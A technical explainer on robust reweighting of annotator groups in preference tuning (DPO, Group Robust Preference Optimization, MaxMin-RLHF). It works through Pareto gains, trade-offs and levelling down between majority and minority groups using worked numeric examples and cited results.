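# When robust reweighting of preference data helps every group, and when it trades one group against another

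## Preference data, groups, and what counts as a gain for everyone

Preference tuning is a late stage in training a language model, in which developers adjust the model towards answers that people like better. They use a large set of comparisons. For each one, a person reads two answers to the same question and marks the better one. These people come from different countries, age groups and political camps, and they do not always want the same thing from an answer. When developers pool all the comparisons to train one model, it can serve some groups much worse than others.

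One remedy is robust reweighting, which raises the weight of the groups with the highest loss during training, usually to make the worst group's loss as small as possible. The other groups may do worse as a result, or they may gain too. To tell which has happened, we need to know what the loss measures, how it divides between groups, and what "better for everyone" means.

### From a comparison to a training loss

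A preference comparison consists of a prompt $x$, an answer $y_c$ that the annotator chose and an answer $y_r$ that the annotator rejected. Annotators often mark their choice on a five- or eight-point scale, but developers usually keep only which answer they preferred. "Chosen" means only that the annotator preferred that answer to the other one. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) that both answers may be wrong and a model can still learn from the comparison.

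The usual statistical model for such data, the Bradley-Terry model, is much older than language models. Bradley, in *Paired Comparisons*, names food technology, marketing research and sports competition as the main fields of application for paired comparisons. The model gives every answer a hidden score $r$, and the probability that a judge prefers one answer to another depends only on the gap between their scores:

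$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give 50%, a gap of one point gives 73%, and a gap of two points gives 88%. Adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change the percentage.

A reward model is a language model with an extra output layer that turns a prompt and an answer into one such score. Developers fit it by minimising the average of

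$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

over the comparisons. The loss falls as the chosen answer's score rises above the rejected one's. A reward model that gives both answers the same score has a loss of $\ln 2$, about 0.693, and anything above that is worse than tossing a coin.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then uses the reward model as a stand-in for the annotators. The language model $\pi_\theta$ writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm shifts $\pi_\theta$ towards answers with high scores, maximising

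$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big).$$

The second term is a penalty based on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. It compares the model in training with a frozen reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the same model before preference tuning, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on text like its training text, and without the penalty the language model can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

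The same paper showed how to do without a separate reward model. The penalised objective has an exact solution, $\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the score gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

$Z(x)$ is expensive to compute, but it depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so the term cancels. Put the model in training in the place of $\pi^*$, and what is left of the score is

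$$s_\theta(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The loss of direct preference optimization (DPO) is the reward model's loss with $s_\theta$ as the score:

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(y_c) - s_\theta(y_r)\big)\big]$$

At the start of training, $\pi_\theta$ equals $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and the loss is 0.693 for every group. After that, the more wrongly the model ranks a pair, the more weight the pair has in the gradient. Plain DPO therefore already gives extra influence to badly fitted comparisons, whoever made them. Group weights add to this effect and apply to whole groups.

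### Splitting the loss by group

A group is a set of annotators or users whose comparisons developers track separately, such as the people from one country. The majority is the group with the larger share of the training data, whatever its share of the population. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, compute the DPO loss on each group's comparisons alone, which gives one number $L_g$ per group, and train on a weighted sum:

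$$L(\theta; w) = \sum_g w_g L_g(\theta), \qquad w_g \ge 0, \quad \sum_g w_g = 1$$

Their method changes the group weights $w_g$ as training proceeds. Static weighting, which the literature on multi-task learning calls scalarization, fixes them in advance.

Ordinary pooled training also minimizes a weighted average of the group losses. If 8,000 of 10,000 comparisons come from the majority and 2,000 from the minority, the average loss is $0.8\,L_{\text{maj}} + 0.2\,L_{\text{min}}$. A developer who pools the data without thinking about groups is still using weights of 0.8 and 0.2, which depend on who signed up for the work and how many comparisons each person finished. With equal group weights, each minority comparison would count four times as much as a majority one.

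*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) recommends correcting this problem with poststratification, a method from survey research that reweights an unrepresentative sample to match the population it should represent. Developers of translation systems use a cruder rule. *On the Pareto Front of Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2023) describes how they apply weights by sampling, so that a task with weight 0.3 makes up 30% of each training batch. They usually make each task's weight proportional to its share of the data raised to the power $1/T$. Setting $T=1$ gives plain pooling, and setting $T=2$ changes the 80/20 split to 67/33.

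The effect of the weights is easiest to see on a single prompt where the groups want opposite things. Suppose 90% of the majority prefer answer 1 and 90% of the minority prefer answer 2. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) shows that a single reward model fitted to pooled data reproduces the weighted average of the groups' preferences, which here is $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74$ in favour of answer 1. The majority's loss is then 0.41 and the minority's is 1.24, far worse than the 0.69 from a coin toss. Equal weights bring the prediction to 0.5, which lowers the minority's loss to 0.69 but raises the majority's to the same value.

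A minority can also lose out when its preferences don't conflict with the majority's. Chakraborty and colleagues also built a dataset of film reviews in which the majority wanted positive sentiment and cared little about length, while the minority wanted short texts and was indifferent to sentiment. The model they trained with a single reward wrote very positive reviews but did not keep them short. A short, positive review would have suited both groups, so there was at least room to improve the minority's results with little loss to the majority.

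Pooling has another effect that group weights alone do not fix. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that a mixture of groups, each following its own Bradley-Terry model, does not in general follow any single Bradley-Terry model. With unlimited data, DPO on the pool ranks answers by Borda count, which is the chance that a random annotator prefers the answer to a random alternative. In their example, one third of users strongly want long summaries, one third strongly want short ones, and the rest slightly favour medium length. Averaging the users' rewards ranks long and short above medium, but Borda count ranks medium first because it depends only on how often an answer is preferred, not how strongly.

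All of this requires a record of who made each comparison, and such records are scarce. OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early model tuned with RLHF, relied on about 40 contractors. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), they agreed with one another about 73% of the time, but most comparisons had only one labeller, so the data don't show where they disagreed. The researchers split the labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the preferences of the labellers they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy and those of the held-out labellers with 69.6%, so preferences overlapped heavily within this small, mostly English-speaking pool. The researchers also suggested giving a minority's preferences more weight for text that disproportionately affects that minority.

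Anthropic's HH dataset drew on roughly 115 annotators, but *MixDPO* (2026) notes that it was released without annotator information for each comparison, so nobody can split its loss by group. Community Alignment, a newer dataset built for diversity, covers 3,196 annotators and includes background information about them. Lambert reports that in most popular datasets for DPO, a strong language model rather than a human annotator picked the preferred response.

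### Pareto gains and trade-offs

Suppose a developer trains four models and measures each group's loss on the same data. The numbers are invented.

| Model | Majority loss | Minority loss | Average at 0.8/0.2 | Average at 0.5/0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (baseline) | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.532 | 0.580 |
| B | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.504 | 0.540 |
| C | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.542 | 0.545 |
| D | 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.488 | 0.545 |

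The baseline is the model trained without robust reweighting. Moving from A to B lowers both groups' losses, so it is a Pareto gain, a change that makes at least one group better off and none worse off. Chen and colleagues describe this as B Pareto dominating A. Moving from A to C is a trade-off because it lowers the minority's loss by 0.11 but raises the majority's by 0.04.

The Pareto front is the set of attainable results in which no group can do better without another doing worse. Among these four models, it consists of B, C and D. A is not on the front because B and D each beat it for both groups. The front could change if more models were trained, since a fifth might dominate all four.

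Which model on the front is best depends on how a developer weighs the groups. D is best with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, B is best with equal weights, and C is best if only the worse-off group counts, although C ranks below the baseline on the pooled average. How far changing the weights can move a model along the front, and whether it can move a model onto the front at all, depends on whether training reaches the minimum of the weighted loss.

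Whether a model is a Pareto gain depends on the baseline. Model B helps both groups relative to A, but relative to D it is a trade-off, with the minority ahead by 0.04 and the majority behind by 0.03. D might just be A trained with a better learning rate. A report that robust reweighting "helped every group" therefore tells the reader little unless it identifies the baseline and how it was trained.

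Whether a change helps every group also depends on the measure. Training loss is computed on the comparisons used to fit the model, and held-out loss on comparisons kept aside. Accuracy is the share of pairs that the model ranks correctly, and win rate is how often judges prefer its answers to those of another model. These measures can disagree. Suppose a group has two comparisons. One model gives the chosen answers probabilities of 0.60 and 0.60, for an accuracy of 100% and an average loss of 0.51. Another gives them 0.95 and 0.45, for an accuracy of 50% and an average loss of 0.42. Switching from the first model to the second would help the group by loss and harm it by accuracy.

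Win rate is even less directly tied to group loss, because it depends on text that the model writes itself. DPO widens the gap between chosen and rejected answers, but Lambert notes that it often lowers the probability of both, which leaves open what the model will write instead. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that, in InstructGPT's supervised stage before RLHF, validation loss began to worsen after one pass through the data, but further passes improved human ratings. Someone looking only at group losses would have stopped training early.

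### Shared and group-conditioned models

In the example with opposite preferences, the trouble came from using a shared model, which receives only the prompt and so must make the same prediction for both groups. A group-conditioned model also receives the group. Ramesh and colleagues add the group's name or description to the prompt, so that $x$ becomes $x_g$. Such a model could predict 0.9 for the majority and 0.1 for the minority, which would reduce both losses to 0.33, a result that no weighting of a shared model can achieve.

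Shirali and colleagues point out that a single policy is necessary when the system cannot observe the user's type, and that it may be preferable where a common standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste. A Pareto gain in a group-conditioned model shows that the groups could share parameters without worsening each other's results, but not that they would accept the same answers, which a single policy would have to give them.

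### What tasks and languages can teach about groups

Few experiments reweight human groups in preference tuning, and much of the relevant evidence comes from multi-task learning, where one model learns several tasks at once. The mathematics is the same. In multilingual translation, each direction, such as English to French, has its own loss $L_i$, and the developer minimises $\sum_i w_i L_i$. Large and small languages compete for one set of parameters much as majority and minority groups do. Translation also takes little enough compute to study at scale. Chen and colleagues trained over 200 models to trace how results change with the weights.

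*Dealing with Disagreements* (Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) provides a precedent for the step from tasks to people, because it treated each annotator as a separate task. Its network processed each social-media post through shared layers, then predicted each annotator's label through a small output layer specific to that annotator. The two datasets, one with 18 annotators and the other with 82, covered hate speech and six emotions. Across the seven classification tasks, this method matched or beat training on the majority vote.

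The analogy is weakest where people contradict each other. A request for French and a request for Chinese are different inputs, so no model has to satisfy both with one output, but two annotators can choose differently between the same two answers. *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports that in MultiPref, a set of 10,461 comparisons each labelled by two crowdworkers and two screened experts, the two experts disagreed on 50.1% of items. Some of that disagreement is surely individual noise unrelated to groups, but any systematic part is a conflict that translation data hardly ever contains. Davani and colleagues did have contradictory labels for the same text, but they handled them with separate output layers, which makes their network closer to a group-conditioned model than to a shared one. Results from multi-task learning therefore carry over best to groups with different prompts or to group-conditioned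 models. When a shared model is trained on opposite preferences for the same prompt, those results are likely to make a gain for every group look easier than it is.

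## Robust reweighting methods and their results group by group

Two methods published in 2024 apply robust reweighting to preference tuning. Group Robust Preference Optimization changes the group weights inside the DPO loss. MaxMin-RLHF trains a separate reward model for each group, then tunes the language model for whichever group is currently worst off. Both methods helped the groups that were doing badly. Their effects on the other groups are harder to determine because researchers in this field often report only the average and the worst group's results.

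### Group Robust Preference Optimization

Ramesh and colleagues replace the average loss with the loss of the worst-off group:

$$\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta) \;=\; \min_\theta \max_{w} \sum_g w_g L_g(\theta)$$

The two sides are equal because a weighted average is largest when all the weight is on the largest number. The right-hand side is easier to train with because the weights can shift gradually, whereas the worst group may change from one step to the next.

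Let $N$ be the number of comparisons in the pool and $N_g$ the number from group $g$. Each training step then has three parts:

1. Draw a comparison at random from the pool and compute its loss $\ell$. A group with 80% of the data comes up 80% of the time.
2. Multiply that group's weight by $e^{\eta N \ell / N_g}$, where $\eta$ is a step size, and divide all the weights by their sum.
3. Take a gradient step on the comparison, scaled by $N w_g / N_g$.

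In the same pool of 8,000 majority and 2,000 minority comparisons, each group starts with a weight of 0.5, and $\eta = 0.1$. If the first draw is a minority comparison with a loss of 1.0, $N/N_g$ is 5, so the minority's weight grows by a factor of $e^{0.5} = 1.65$, to 0.824. Dividing both weights by their sum, 1.324, gives 0.622 for the minority and 0.378 for the majority. This comparison's gradient is then multiplied by $5 \times 0.622 = 3.11$.

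The second draw is a majority comparison with a loss of 0.5. Here $N/N_g$ is 1.25 and the factor is $e^{0.0625} = 1.064$. The majority's weight rises to 0.402, or 0.392 after rescaling, and the comparison's gradient is multiplied by $1.25 \times 0.392 = 0.49$.

The majority gained weight in the second step, even though it is the better-served group, because each step raises only the weight of the group drawn. Over many steps the group sizes cancel, because the majority is drawn four times as often but each of its draws counts a quarter as much. After $t$ steps, the ratio of the minority's weight to the majority's has grown by a factor of about $e^{\eta t (L_{\text{min}} - L_{\text{maj}})}$. With losses of 1.0 for the minority and 0.5 for the majority, this factor is 1.28 after five steps and 12 after fifty. The weights keep shifting as long as the losses differ.

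Ramesh and colleagues prove that, if the loss is convex, the worst-group loss approaches the best attainable value at a rate of $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ steps. The proof applies to a language model if only the last layer is trained, but not if the whole network is. The bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the smallest group's share of the data, so it is about three times looser for a minority of 2% than for one of 20%.

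### What happened to the groups that lost weight

Ramesh and colleagues first tested their method on synthetic data with two groups and 300 comparisons, using a model with four parameters. They compared it with plain training and with a static weighting that gives both groups equal weight. They ran it with DPO and with identity preference optimization (IPO), a variant whose squared loss targets a fixed gap between the two answers' scores, whereas DPO keeps widening the gap. When the groups differed only in size, robust reweighting gave a slightly lower loss for the worst group than equal weights did. Its advantage was larger when one group's comparisons were also harder to learn, a difference that weighting by size does not address.

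The two groups in the main synthetic tests want exactly the same answers, as multiplying out the reward formulas shows. They compete only because the features come in a different order for each group, so no single setting of the four parameters fits both. In a variant in an appendix, the groups truly disagree, because they share the same features but value them differently, and the model cannot distinguish the groups. When one group's data was also harder to learn, robust IPO overfitted and picked worse answers for the worst-off group than plain IPO did. Robust DPO still performed best. All these tests report the maximum over the groups, so they don't show whether the better-off group gained or lost.

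For their test on a real language model, Ramesh and colleagues used Gemma-2B and GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of 2,554 survey questions with the share of each country's respondents who chose each option. They used five countries: Nigeria (572 questions), Egypt (570), India (376), China (309) and Japan (712). For each question, they treated the country's most popular option as the chosen answer and a random other option as the rejected one. Each prompt named the country, so the model was group-conditioned.

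The paper compares training the model with IPO and with its robust version, averaging results over five random seeds. Robust reweighting lowered the worst group's test loss, raised its accuracy and narrowed the gap between the best group (1) and the worst (5). Weight moved towards groups 2 and 5, which had the lowest accuracy even before preference tuning, and away from groups 1, 3 and 4. The paper doesn't match the group numbers to countries. If they follow the order in which it lists the countries, groups 2 and 5 are Egypt and Japan. Japan has the most data, so the weights would be correcting for difficulty rather than a shortage of data.

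The results for groups 1, 3 and 4 matter most here, but the evidence on them is thin. Their test losses appear only as bars in a chart, with no figures in the text. The appendix charts every group's final accuracy under the robust method but not under plain IPO. The narrower gap is consistent with either a shared benefit or a trade-off. A 200-point fall in group 5's loss would narrow the gap by 100 points if group 1's loss fell by 100, and by 300 points if group 1's loss rose by 100.

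The two runs differed in learning rate as well as in weights. The robust version used $6 \times 10^{-5}$ and plain IPO used half that, in each case the best setting found for that method. Ten percent of the questions were held out for testing, so China's results come from about 31 questions.

Ramesh and colleagues do not claim a gain for everyone. They warn that minimising the worst group's loss can harm average performance, and that the method offers no significant advantage when the groups have equal amounts of data and are about equally hard to learn. For developers who care about the average as well, they propose a mixed objective:

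$$(1-\chi)\sum_g \mu_g L_g(\theta) + \chi \max_g L_g(\theta)$$

The $\mu_g$ are fixed group weights, and $\chi$ runs from 0 (static weighting) to 1 (worst group only). Each group's weight is always at least $(1-\chi)\mu_g$. With two groups, equal $\mu_g$ and $\chi = 0.5$, this minimum is 0.25. The paper leaves the choice of $\chi$ to future work.

Results were less favourable in a later retest. Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, propose a method that guards against changes in group shares, prompts and preferences. In one comparison, they switched on only the group part, which they describe as equivalent to Group Robust Preference Optimization. They sorted a dataset of emotional texts into six clusters by similarity, so the groups are kinds of text, not kinds of people. The table shows the change in accuracy from plain DPO, in percentage points.

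| Test data | Qwen2.5-0.5B, average | Qwen2.5-0.5B, worst group | LLaMA-3.2-1B, average | LLaMA-3.2-1B, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | −1.97 | −0.51 | +0.28 | +0.83 |
| Different group shares | +1.16 | +0.61 | +0.38 | −0.05 |
| Reworded prompts | +0.29 | +1.30 | +0.51 | +0.43 |
| Different preferences | −0.62 | +1.08 | +0.03 | −0.20 |
| All three changes | −0.54 | −0.29 | +0.10 | +0.29 |

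The worst group improved in six of the ten cases, by at most 1.3 points. In two cases, both the average and the worst group got worse. Larger gains were possible on Qwen with test data of the same kind as in training. There, robustness to changes in the prompt alone raised the worst group from 77.8% to 83.8% and lowered the average by about one point. A larger group weight did not produce a similar gain.

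### MaxMin-RLHF and its puzzle

Group Robust Preference Optimization needs a group label for every comparison. Chakraborty and colleagues need to know only which annotator made each comparison, because their method infers the groups. It starts with one reward model per group. In each round, it assigns each annotator to the reward model that best predicts that person's choices, then retrains each model on its assigned annotators' comparisons. This is a form of the expectation-maximization algorithm. In their larger experiment, GPT-4 simulated 60 annotators, 30 from each of two groups with different tastes. After the fourth round, the method had assigned all 60 to the correct group.

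The method then trains the language model in rounds. In each round, it computes the average reward each group's reward model gives to the current language model's answers, finds the group with the lowest average, and runs an ordinary reinforcement learning update on that group's reward alone. The worst-off group therefore gets a weight of 1 for that round, and the others get 0. Finding the worst-off group takes some care, because adding two points to all of one group's Bradley-Terry scores would leave the fit unchanged but could change which group counts as worst off.

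In the film-review experiment, the model trained on a single reward did not satisfy the minority's preference for short texts. The max-min model wrote reviews that were both positive and short.

The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, and its two main results seem to contradict each other. The first concerns a single reward model trained on both groups, with the number of annotators from each group varied. These are its accuracies on held-out comparisons:

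| Majority to minority | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.420 |
| 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 |
| 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 |
| 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 |

Going from 10:1 to 1:1 raises the minority's score by 28 points and lowers the majority's by 5, a favourable trade-off. The majority's loss comes entirely from the last step, from 2:1 to 1:1. Between 10:1 and 2:1 both groups improve, although the majority gains only about one point and the minority stays below the 50% expected by chance.

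The second result is how often the finished language models' answers beat those of the original Tulu2-7B. Chakraborty and colleagues had GPT-4 judge this by each group's standards, on 50 prompts, for three pairs of groups, P1 to P3. In each cell, the first number is for group A, the majority in the unbalanced runs, and the second is for group B.

| Training | P1 | P2 | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5 / 60.0 | 54.5 / 56.0 | 57.8 / 55.6 |
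| Single reward, 1:1 | 56.0 / 52.0 | 53.7 / 54.0 | 55.9 / 52.6 |
| Single reward, 2:1 | 57.8 / 44.0 | 55.6 / 51.7 | 55.6 / 48.9 |
| Single reward, 6:1 | 54.8 / 48.0 | 52.1 / 49.4 | 58.1 / 46.7 |
| Single reward, 10:1 | 55.1 / 45.1 | 54.0 / 46.0 | 56.0 / 45.0 |

Max-min training improves results for both groups over the 1:1 baseline in all three pairs. Compared with whichever single-reward run was best for group A, group A loses at most about one point, which is less than one answer on 50 prompts. The trade-off between groups that was unavoidable in the reward model apparently did not carry over to the language model.

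Part of the explanation is that the two results measure different things. Reward accuracy measures how often a reward model picks the preferred one of two existing answers. If the groups disagree about a pair, a single reward model must be wrong for one of them. A language model can instead write a third answer that both groups like better than the original model's. The groups probably did share some preferences. At 1:1 the two accuracies add up to 1.372. If both groups judged the same test pairs, the sum can exceed 1 only because of pairs on which they agree, so they must have agreed on at least 37% of the test pairs.

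The choice of baseline explains more. The 1:1 run already gives the groups equal weight, and the annotators were evenly split when Chakraborty and colleagues learned the two reward models, so the gain over that run can't come from giving an underweighted minority more weight. The obvious difference is that max-min training used two reward models, each fitted to one group, while the baseline used one model fitted to a mixture. Isolating the effect of robust reweighting would require comparing max-min training with a run that averages the same two reward models, but the tables contain no such run. They support the claim that separate reward models and a max-min policy together can help both groups, but not that the max-min part is responsible. Separate reward models also have a drawback, since a small group has few comparisons to train one on.

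### When the worst-off group is only noisy

A high loss can mean that the model serves a group badly, but it can also mean that the group's labels are unpredictable. If 90% of a consistent group prefer the same answer on every comparison, and only 70% of a noisy group do, even a perfect model has a loss of 0.325 for the consistent group and 0.611 for the noisy one. Robust reweighting still shifts weight toward the noisy group. With $\eta = 0.1$ and both groups already at their minimum loss, 100 steps multiply the noisy group's relative weight by about 17. If the two groups began with equal weights, the noisy group now has about 95% of the total and gains nothing from it. If they compete for parameters, the model serves the consistent group worse as a result.

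*Fairness With Minimal Harm* (2019) describes the general problem for classifiers. Some error remains even with unlimited data, and if the amount differs between groups, equalising their errors requires making the model worse for at least one group.

The usual way to avoid this is to subtract what is unavoidable. Training then minimises the largest excess loss,

$$\max_g \big( L_g(\theta) - L_g^{\text{ref}} \big),$$

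where $L_g^{\text{ref}}$ is the loss of a reference model, such as one trained for group $g$ alone. A noisy group at its minimum has an excess loss of zero and attracts no extra weight. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) compares this criterion, also known as minimax regret, with several alternatives. Its own proposal is to maximise the smallest relative improvement, where a group's relative improvement is the share of its possible gain over a baseline that the model achieves. The criteria can lead to different choices, as three invented models for the consistent and the noisy group show. The baseline here is a coin toss, with a loss of 0.693.

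| Model | Consistent group's loss | Noisy group's loss | Largest excess loss | Smallest relative improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.275 | 25% |
| F | 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.125 | 65% |
| G | 0.35 | 0.67 | 0.059 | 28% |

The worst-group objective picks E, which is barely better than a coin flip for the consistent group. Excess loss picks G, which gives the noisy group little of the small gain available to it. Relative improvement picks F. The choice of criterion matters only because the groups' results trade off against each other. As *Maximin Relative Improvement* points out, if each group can reach its best result whatever the others get, the Pareto front is a single point. All the criteria then pick the same model, which is best for every group.

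Reweighting by excess loss underweights a group whose reference model is badly trained, because that model's loss is too high and makes the group's excess loss look small.

It also matters whether a group's labels are unpredictable because they are careless or because its members have firm but different tastes. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026), a theoretical paper, measures the effect of different tastes as the difference between the average welfare members would have if each got a personal favourite and the most that any single policy could give the group. The difference is zero if all members share a favourite. If it is large, giving the group more weight won't help much, and the group should perhaps be split.

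Another approach to noise works on individual comparisons and ignores groups. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, argue that more data will not remove the noise in preferences, because people are inconsistent and change their minds. Their method needs an estimate $q$ of the probability that people prefer answer 1. It trains the model against the least favourable probability near $q$. If the model leans towards answer 2, that is

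$$\hat p = \min\big\{1,\; q + \sqrt{\rho\, q(1-q)}\big\},$$

where $\rho$ sets how far the probability may move. With $\rho = 0.04$, a value of $q = 0.5$ moves to 0.6, while $q = 0.99$ only just reaches 1. The effect is to penalise confident predictions where opinion is evenly divided. Robust reweighting raises the influence of an unpredictable group, whereas this method makes the model more cautious about unpredictable comparisons. With a single yes-or-no label per comparison and no smoothing it reduces to plain DPO, so it needs repeated labels, a scoring model or another source of probabilities.

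Kim and colleagues guard only against changes in the preferences. Other robust versions of DPO guard against changes in the whole distribution of prompts, answers and labels. Kim and colleagues explain that this may make training concentrate on prompts that hardly ever occur, which slows progress on more common ones.

### Levelling down

Another flaw in the worst-group objective is that it does not distinguish a model that serves the consistent group well from one that neglects it. Once the noisy group's loss has reached its minimum of 0.611, the worst-group loss is 0.611 whether the consistent group's loss is 0.33 or 0.60.

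In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) define levelling down as making better-off groups worse off without benefiting the others. They mainly criticize methods that require equal results. A cancer screening system can reach equality by finding more cancers in the group it serves badly or by missing more in the group it serves well. They object that missing more cancers harms patients only to satisfy a formula. They instead propose minimum standards that keep the harm to every group below a set level without requiring groups to match.

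Better-off groups may have to give something up when a benefit is in fixed supply. *Resource-Constrained Fairness* (Goethals, Delaney and colleagues, 2024) considers such decisions, for example how to award a limited number of scholarships. As long as one group is worse off than another, moving some of the supply to it reduces the greatest harm, so helping the worst-off as much as possible ends in equal harm for all. Group weights are similarly limited because they sum to one, but the quality of a model's answers has no fixed total. Since one group's loss can fall without another's rising, equal losses are not a sensible goal in themselves.

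*Minimax Pareto Fairness* (2020) restricts the choice to models on the Pareto front, then picks the one with the lowest worst-group loss. This rules out harming one group when no other group benefits. With two groups, the method picks the same model as minimising the gap between the groups on the front, but with three or more it may not. Suppose one model has group losses of 0.40, 0.60 and 0.70, and another has 0.50, 0.52 and 0.75. Both can be on the Pareto front, since the second is better for the middle group. The second also has the smaller gap, 0.25 against 0.30, but it is worse for both the best-off and the worst-off groups. A narrower gap is therefore weak evidence that any group gained.

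In training, the mixed objective of Ramesh and colleagues has the same effect as this repair if $\chi$ is below 1 and every $\mu_g$ is above zero. Lowering any group's loss, not just that of the worst-off group, then lowers the objective, so a model cannot minimize it if one group's loss could still be lowered without raising another's. This guarantee does not hold when a group's weight is zero. Lee, Cho and Park (2026) make the same point about objectives such as helpfulness and harmlessness in *Which Preferences to Train On?*. If one of these objectives has a weight of zero, training may miss an improvement in it that would not worsen the others.

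Neither version of the repair guarantees a Pareto gain over the baseline. Among the four invented models A to D in the previous section, minimax Pareto fairness selects C, which is better than the baseline for one group and worse for another. The repair prevents losses that benefit no other group, but it still allows one group to lose so that another can gain.

### Other recent methods

Lee and colleagues apply robust training to trade-offs between objectives, not to groups of annotators. Each prompt states the desired mix of objectives, for example 80% harmless and 20% helpful, and one model is trained to follow all such prompts. During training, the method samples more often the mixes on which the current model performs worst. Compared with other methods on two dialogue datasets and a summarisation task, it reached the best Pareto front in most cases, with the largest advantages in the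 regions that fixed sampling had left undertrained. Because the prompt specifies the mix, training on a difficult mix need not change the model's answers for an easy one, whereas a model shared by annotator groups lacks that information.

*Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) leaves the group weights unchanged and changes the baseline for rewards. It compares an answer's reward with a running average for the user's cluster, while the standard method compares it with the rewards of other answers the model wrote to the same prompt. On film ratings from MovieLens, with the model Qwen3-8B, accuracy rose from 71.9% to 75.7%, and the gap between the best and worst clusters fell from 12.5 to 11.3 points. The accuracy gain disappeared when clusters were assigned at random, so it depended on real differences between users. However, the average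 accuracy and the gap don't show whether the best-served cluster gained or lost.

*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) reports the clearest case of one group losing when another gains. Its method trains no models. It chooses at random among finished ones, with probabilities based on users' votes. On LMArena, where people vote between two models' answers, different groups often favour different models. For the five most disputed pairs of models, two randomly drawn groups disagreed about the winner 42% to 47% of the time, mostly because English and non-English prompts gave different results. Changing the probabilities to protect the worst-off group raised its win rate on held-out votes, but the best-served groups lost a modest amount. The models themselves stayed the same, so a group could gain only from a different choice among them.

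## Why a fully trained model can only trade groups off

Once training has reached the lowest possible weighted loss, no other setting of the parameters lowers one group's loss without raising another's. This is true even though training can produce new models, rather than only choose among finished ones. The proof's conditions show how every group could still gain.

### The proof

Let $\theta^*$ be a model that exactly minimises $\sum_g w_g L_g(\theta)$, with every weight above zero. Suppose some other model $\theta'$ were a Pareto gain over it. Then $L_g(\theta') \le L_g(\theta^*)$ for every group, and the inequality is strict for at least one. Multiply each inequality by its group's weight and add them up. Since no weight is zero, the strict inequality survives:

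$$\sum_g w_g L_g(\theta') < \sum_g w_g L_g(\theta^*)$$

But $\theta^*$ already has the lowest weighted loss, so $\theta'$ cannot exist.

*Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2022) gives this result for tasks. The result does not require similar groups, convex losses or sensible weights. Pooled training reaches the Pareto front with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, as it does with equal weights. In the earlier table of four models, model B beats model A for both groups, so model A cannot be the exact minimum for any positive weights.

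The result also applies to methods other than robust reweighting. If the baseline exactly minimises the pooled loss, no training method that searches the same set of models can find a Pareto gain over it.

With two groups, the same reasoning puts a price on the trade. Suppose a developer raises the minority's weight from $w$ to $w'$ and minimises exactly both times. Let $\Delta_{\text{min}}$ be the fall in the minority's loss and $\Delta_{\text{maj}}$ the rise in the majority's. The old model was best under the old weights and the new model is best under the new ones, which gives

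$$\frac{w}{1-w}\,\Delta_{\text{min}} \;\le\; \Delta_{\text{maj}} \;\le\; \frac{w'}{1-w'}\,\Delta_{\text{min}}.$$

Because $w'$ is larger than $w$, both inequalities can hold only if $\Delta_{\text{min}}$ is zero or positive. Raising the minority's weight therefore never increases the minority's loss and never reduces the majority's. Raising it from 0.2 to 0.5 increases the majority's loss by between 0.25 and 1 for each unit by which the minority's loss falls.

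### What the proof assumes

Real training rarely reaches the exact minimum. If the baseline's weighted loss is $\varepsilon$ above the minimum, a Pareto gain can lower group $g$'s loss by at most $\varepsilon / w_g$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the limit is 0.05 for a minority with a weight of 0.2 and 0.0125 for a majority with a weight of 0.8, so unfinished training leaves the most room for improvement in the group with the least weight. Training can also settle in a local minimum, where the proof rules out only Pareto gains from nearby models.

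Large models with plenty of data can still behave almost as the theory predicts. Xin and colleagues trained models to translate from English into French and Chinese, with 41 million French examples and 26 million Chinese ones, and varied the share of French from 10% to 90%. The losses formed a clear front, along which raising the share of French improved French translation and worsened Chinese.

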